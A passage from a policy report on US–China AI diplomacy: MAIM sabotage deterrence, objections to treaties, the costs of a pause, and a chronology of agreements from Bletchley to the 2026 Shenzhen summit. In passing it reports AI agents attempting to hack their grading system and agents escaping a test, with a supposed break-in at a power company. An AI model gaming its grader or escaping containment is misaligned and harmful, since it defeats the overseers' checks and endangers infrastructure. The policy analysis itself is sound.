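But the conflict between leader and follower returns when a warning sign requires a stop. The leader will usually reach the sign first. If only the leader must stop, the follower can catch up or overtake it, and if both must stop, the follower remains in second place. Each side would also have a motive to dispute the evidence, especially on automated research, which is hard to observe from outside. Negotiators would have to set the thresholds soon, since some of the warning signs, such as the OpenAI agents' attempt to hack their grading system, have already appeared.

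### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from rushing towards superintelligence, even without a signed agreement. In their view, a state that rushes ahead threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Those rivals therefore have reason to corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres.

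They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on its own judgement of what a rival's training run might lead to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this requires a red line that the rival knows about and both sides can monitor, the ability to carry out the sabotage, and the will to do so. A red line might be training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, but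 progress towards that level is gradual and a developer can keep the results secret. The paper also notes that past sabotage mostly happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between Washington and Beijing.

History gives some reason to doubt that a government would have the will to act against a rival's programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

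Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the main dangers of a race, but think carefully designed deterrence might help to avoid a race. Such deterrence also depends on governments expecting AI to bring decisive power, because a government that doesn't expect this has little reason to risk a war over someone else's project. Carlsmith finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable", partly because a country that learned to defend its data centres would no longer be deterred. The one real advantage he sees is that it could emerge without negotiation.

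Sabotage may be more useful as a penalty within an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could build approved data centres where the others could destroy them if cooperation broke down. A country could also reduce its rivals' motive to attack by reassuring them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Words alone would hardly be enough, since a government planning to make such threats would say the same thing.

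### The case against treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They make several arguments:

- States cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at risk, and AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".
- Checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and private code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to grant.
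- People disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" means even within one country, so countries with opposed political systems have little hope of agreeing.
- If the United States limits its industry, others will use the time to catch up or move ahead.

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy argued that rules on AI would hurt the United States more than China, because Beijing takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations.

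The Soviet germ weapons programme supports the warning about cheating. Neither side can rely on goodwill to prevent it, which is a reason to choose limits whose violation would be visible. McBride and Thierer accept that monitoring worked for nuclear weapons because the necessary components were scarce, expensive or bulky. They expected AI training to quickly stop needing such components. That has not happened yet at the frontier, where the largest runs still need around 100,000 chips.

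Their argument about values is strong against treaties on fairness or human rights, but it barely applies to an agreement like Wagman's, which covers only a few catastrophes. Their argument about catching up works best against a limit that binds only one side. A limit on both sides would give China time to catch up only if China cheated or the terms allowed it to keep advancing.

### How long could restraint last, and is it worth having?

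Carlsmith is more hopeful than the opponents of treaties but doubts that restraint could last for decades. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI system capable of ending the world. Software progress limits how long that confidence could last. He uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. If the requirement halved every two to three months, as MIRI's high estimate implies, the cheat with a tenth of the compute would need only seven to ten months.

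If an agreement paused AI development, someone would also have to decide when it could safely resume. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next model without passing those secrets to competitors, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft. An international body would employ Chinese and American staff, and each government would assume that whatever it showed them would reach its rival. The leading country might have to give up its advantage in methods to get permission to continue. An agreement that only stopped development would avoid this problem, but it would block some of the safety research that a pause is supposed to allow.

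Delay also has a downside, because safe superintelligence might prevent other deaths and disasters. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much one cares about people alive now compared with future generations. He thinks the early years of a pause would easily achieve that, but decades of pausing might not.

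His larger worries are that an international system could concentrate power in whoever ran it, and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. He thinks advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit the second risk. He still favours preparing to slow down, because a government that assumes its rival will never cooperate may lead that rival to refuse.

### Which comes first, regulation or a deal?

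Nur Laiq argues in *Want AI Regulation?* that a deal between the United States and China should come first. Laiq compares the present race to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories competed to make the bombs. The argument is politically attractive because members of Congress who fear losing to China could vote for limits that already bound China.

ChinaTalk supports the opposite conclusion. If slowing down would use up less of the American lead than people assume, the United States could regulate without waiting for Beijing. The laws in California, New York and Illinois show that at least modest rules do not need a treaty.

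Regulating at home first may also help a government get a deal. A government that asks its rival to slow down while leaving its own companies free invites suspicion that it wants an advantage. Restricting those companies is better evidence that it believes in the danger, because a government that thought the danger was imaginary would not hold them back. A government also needs legal power over its developers to keep a promise about them. The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI safety, so Beijing could reasonably ask whether an American commitment would outlast the president who made it.

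Going first worked in some Cold War cases, such as the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 and President Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Neither move left its country defenceless, which is probably why each government could risk it.

Whether the United States should act before China therefore depends on how much of its lead it would lose. It can adopt a rule that delays developers by days without an agreement, though this would do little to show Beijing that it is sincere. Opening American laboratories to outside evaluators would be stronger evidence and would build skills that inspectors could later use. If a limit would reduce the lead by months, it is safer for both countries to act at the same time. Congress could pass such a limit in advance and have it take effect only when China adopts a matching one.

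### What each side would give up

A narrow agreement avoids most of these difficulties because it requires little of either government. The Indian Express column *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* describes notification of serious incidents as the most feasible step, followed by shared methods for testing models. Neither step would restrict what a country can build.

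| Agreement | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Some secrecy about its accidents | The same |
| Use common safety tests | Some secrecy about its methods | The same, and it may reveal how far behind it is |
| Brake at agreed warning signs | The freedom to continue when it reaches them first | The chance to overtake while the leader stops, if both must brake |
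| Halt frontier training | The use of its advantage in chips | The hope of catching up by training better models |

The two countries could also agree to hold back in areas where both are losing. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes how each country is moving towards banning the other's AI models. American companies such as Airbnb use Chinese models, and Chinese researchers use American ones through foreign intermediaries, so bans would hurt both countries. A mutual promise not to restrict this trade would benefit both without requiring either to slow its AI development.

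Pacing lies somewhere between the narrow measures and a halt. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what it would mean in practice. Until somebody specifies the limit, neither government can work out what it would be giving up.

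## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have announced several agreements on AI since 2023, but none limits what either country can build. Rivals can promise to talk, open a channel for urgent messages, state a principle together, or accept a limit that each can check. The fourth premise is that no agreement could reliably slow a rival, and only a checkable limit would show that this is wrong about AI. The weaker steps are still evidence of how willing each government is to try.

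### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but did not agree to any specific rules.

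Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco two weeks later, and Fudan University in Shanghai traces the two governments' official talks on AI to that meeting. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides had different aims and issued no joint statement.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The promise required little of the United States, which already had such a policy, and neither country offered the other a way to verify compliance.

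### Beijing: an agreement to talk

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same.

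Specialists disagreed about how valuable this was. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed a more pragmatic approach. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run from Stanford University, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

The first AI talks of Trump's presidency followed on 20 September in New York, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were negotiating trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI talks in a single sentence with no details. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two teams discussed risks and public benefits and agreed to create a channel for major incidents.

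Bessent and He are economic officials who also manage the dispute over tariffs. They meet often and can speak for their presidents, which helps. But if AI safety is one item in a trade negotiation, a quarrel over soybeans or chips could stop the safety talks too.

### Washington: a dialogue and a channel

Xi came to Washington for a state visit a few days later and met Trump at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the American fact sheet, which contains three commitments on AI:

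- The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits.
- The next exchange would take place by November 2026.
- They would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents".

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term in the dialogue's title does not refer specifically to systems far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Chinese statements have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

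In its own statement, China confirmed the channel and the November dialogue. It also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The written commitments from Washington are the firmest of 2026 because both governments published them.

Trump almost immediately limited what the dialogue could achieve. He ruled out a slowdown and told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Outside groups have measured a lead about half that long.

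### What would the incident channel carry?

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which also left both sides free to build what they liked. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. By mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

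The dialogue could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation. Bessent had this sort of danger in mind when he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

The US government can warn China about an AI incident only if it knows about it. No federal law requires American developers to report incidents, although California law requires them to tell the state. To give a warning, either government would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Since neither has published a list of what it must report, a government that did not report an incident would not clearly be breaking its commitment.

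### Shenzhen: a principle that one side announced

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next round would lead to incident alerts between the two countries and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more specific than anything in the September fact sheet. Testing methods also reveal less than a model's design, so exchanging them need not conflict with Trump's refusal to open up.

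Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The first rule would require a human to be involved when a drone selects a single truck to destroy, while the other two might let the drone do so alone once a commander had approved the operation.

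None of the written statements released after the talks included the military agreement, according to the American broadcaster VOA. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Xi had used almost the same phrase about human control in September, in opening remarks that ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

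The two versions are consistent, but anyone who later accused China of breaking the agreement could cite only an American official's interview.

Trump's own account was also vague. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The same day, he told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

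Even a carefully worded agreement would be hard to check. An observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person chose the target, approved a computer's choice or learned of it afterwards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour without examining them would satisfy Bessent's wording. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

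The principle is therefore wider than the nuclear promise of 2024, since it covers ordinary weapons, but weaker in form.

### Did the November dialogue meet?

The governments were reluctant to discuss the dialogue's timetable. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 21 November UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming.

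Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it covered. The September promise may not have required a separate meeting. The Korea Times said "the next exchange" probably referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two countries met the deadline when Trump and Xi discussed AI for part of a morning or afternoon of talks.

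Trade officials were less secretive that week. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry confirmed the meeting the next day, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. The ministry's description of the talks was bland.

### Rivalry in the same weeks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

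Washington had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups when asked about the agreement on 16 November.

The talks restrained Washington a little. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the trip, explaining, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Delaying a restriction to protect a meeting is a much smaller concession than offering to lift one in return for safety commitments.

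On 16 October, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim of the controls, so they are partly a safety measure, though they also protect Chinese technology from rivals.

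An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, which DefenseScoop described in December, set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is to unite the American drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027. It would not break the principle that Bessent had announced ten days before the memo, as long as people stay involved in major operations. Bessent saw no conflict between that principle and competition, and told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

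### Rules for autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to write the text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

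China has been more welcoming, at least in words. In late November it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports.

The Geneva process could supply the definitions missing from Shenzhen. It is weak evidence of whether rivals would limit frontier AI, because it concerns how armies use weapons and would not restrict which models developers train.

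### How binding is each step?

| Date | Step | Form | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint text with many countries | Stated principle |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks on AI | No joint statement | Talk |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Written American account | Stated principle |
| May 2026 | Promise of an AI dialogue | Chinese statement, absent from the American fact sheet | Talk |
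| September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Statements by both governments | Talk |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | Communication channel, with no published rules |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | American interview, with a vaguer Chinese account | Stated principle |
| November 2026 | Drafting of rules on autonomous weapons | Decision by a UN conference | Talk, which could lead to a limit |

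None of the steps the United States and China have agreed on so far is a verifiable limit on AI. The two governments have not publicly tried to negotiate one for frontier AI, so their record doesn't show that such a limit is impossible.

### A beginning or a gesture?

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the September summit offered something new, because regular contact between officials and armed forces could make stable relations more durable than friendship between two presidents would. The political scientist Sarah Kreps was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

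By November some analysts thought even modest talks were becoming harder. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after the scandal over Nvidia chips, because Beijing could see American officials fighting each other and did not know whom to talk to. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects each side to respond more readily to the other's restrictions once the new Congress meets in January. One bill before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which another analyst called a likely red line for Beijing.

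The sceptics are right about what the two governments have achieved, since so far they have promised almost nothing that would require a sacrifice. It is too early to test Wang's argument about what regular contact might make possible. That argument would look stronger if the governments used the incident channel, or at least published rules for it.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese experts rejected calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like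 those in aviation.

These men advise the government but don't speak for it. If the government shares their view, the third premise is correct about a general slowdown, but the two countries might still agree on standards for the most dangerous systems. Gao's exception resembles Wagman's proposal to brake at agreed warning signs. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, so he at least regards the danger as real.

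Abiri, who argued against sacrificing regulation to the race, suggests in his Caixin column that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before releasing a system. Both countries already have some practice with this, through China's security assessments and American companies' tests. An agreement on common tests would also give the incident channel a clearer purpose, because each side would better understand what the other considers dangerous.

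Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*. AI may not get much of the two presidents' time, because they still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January.
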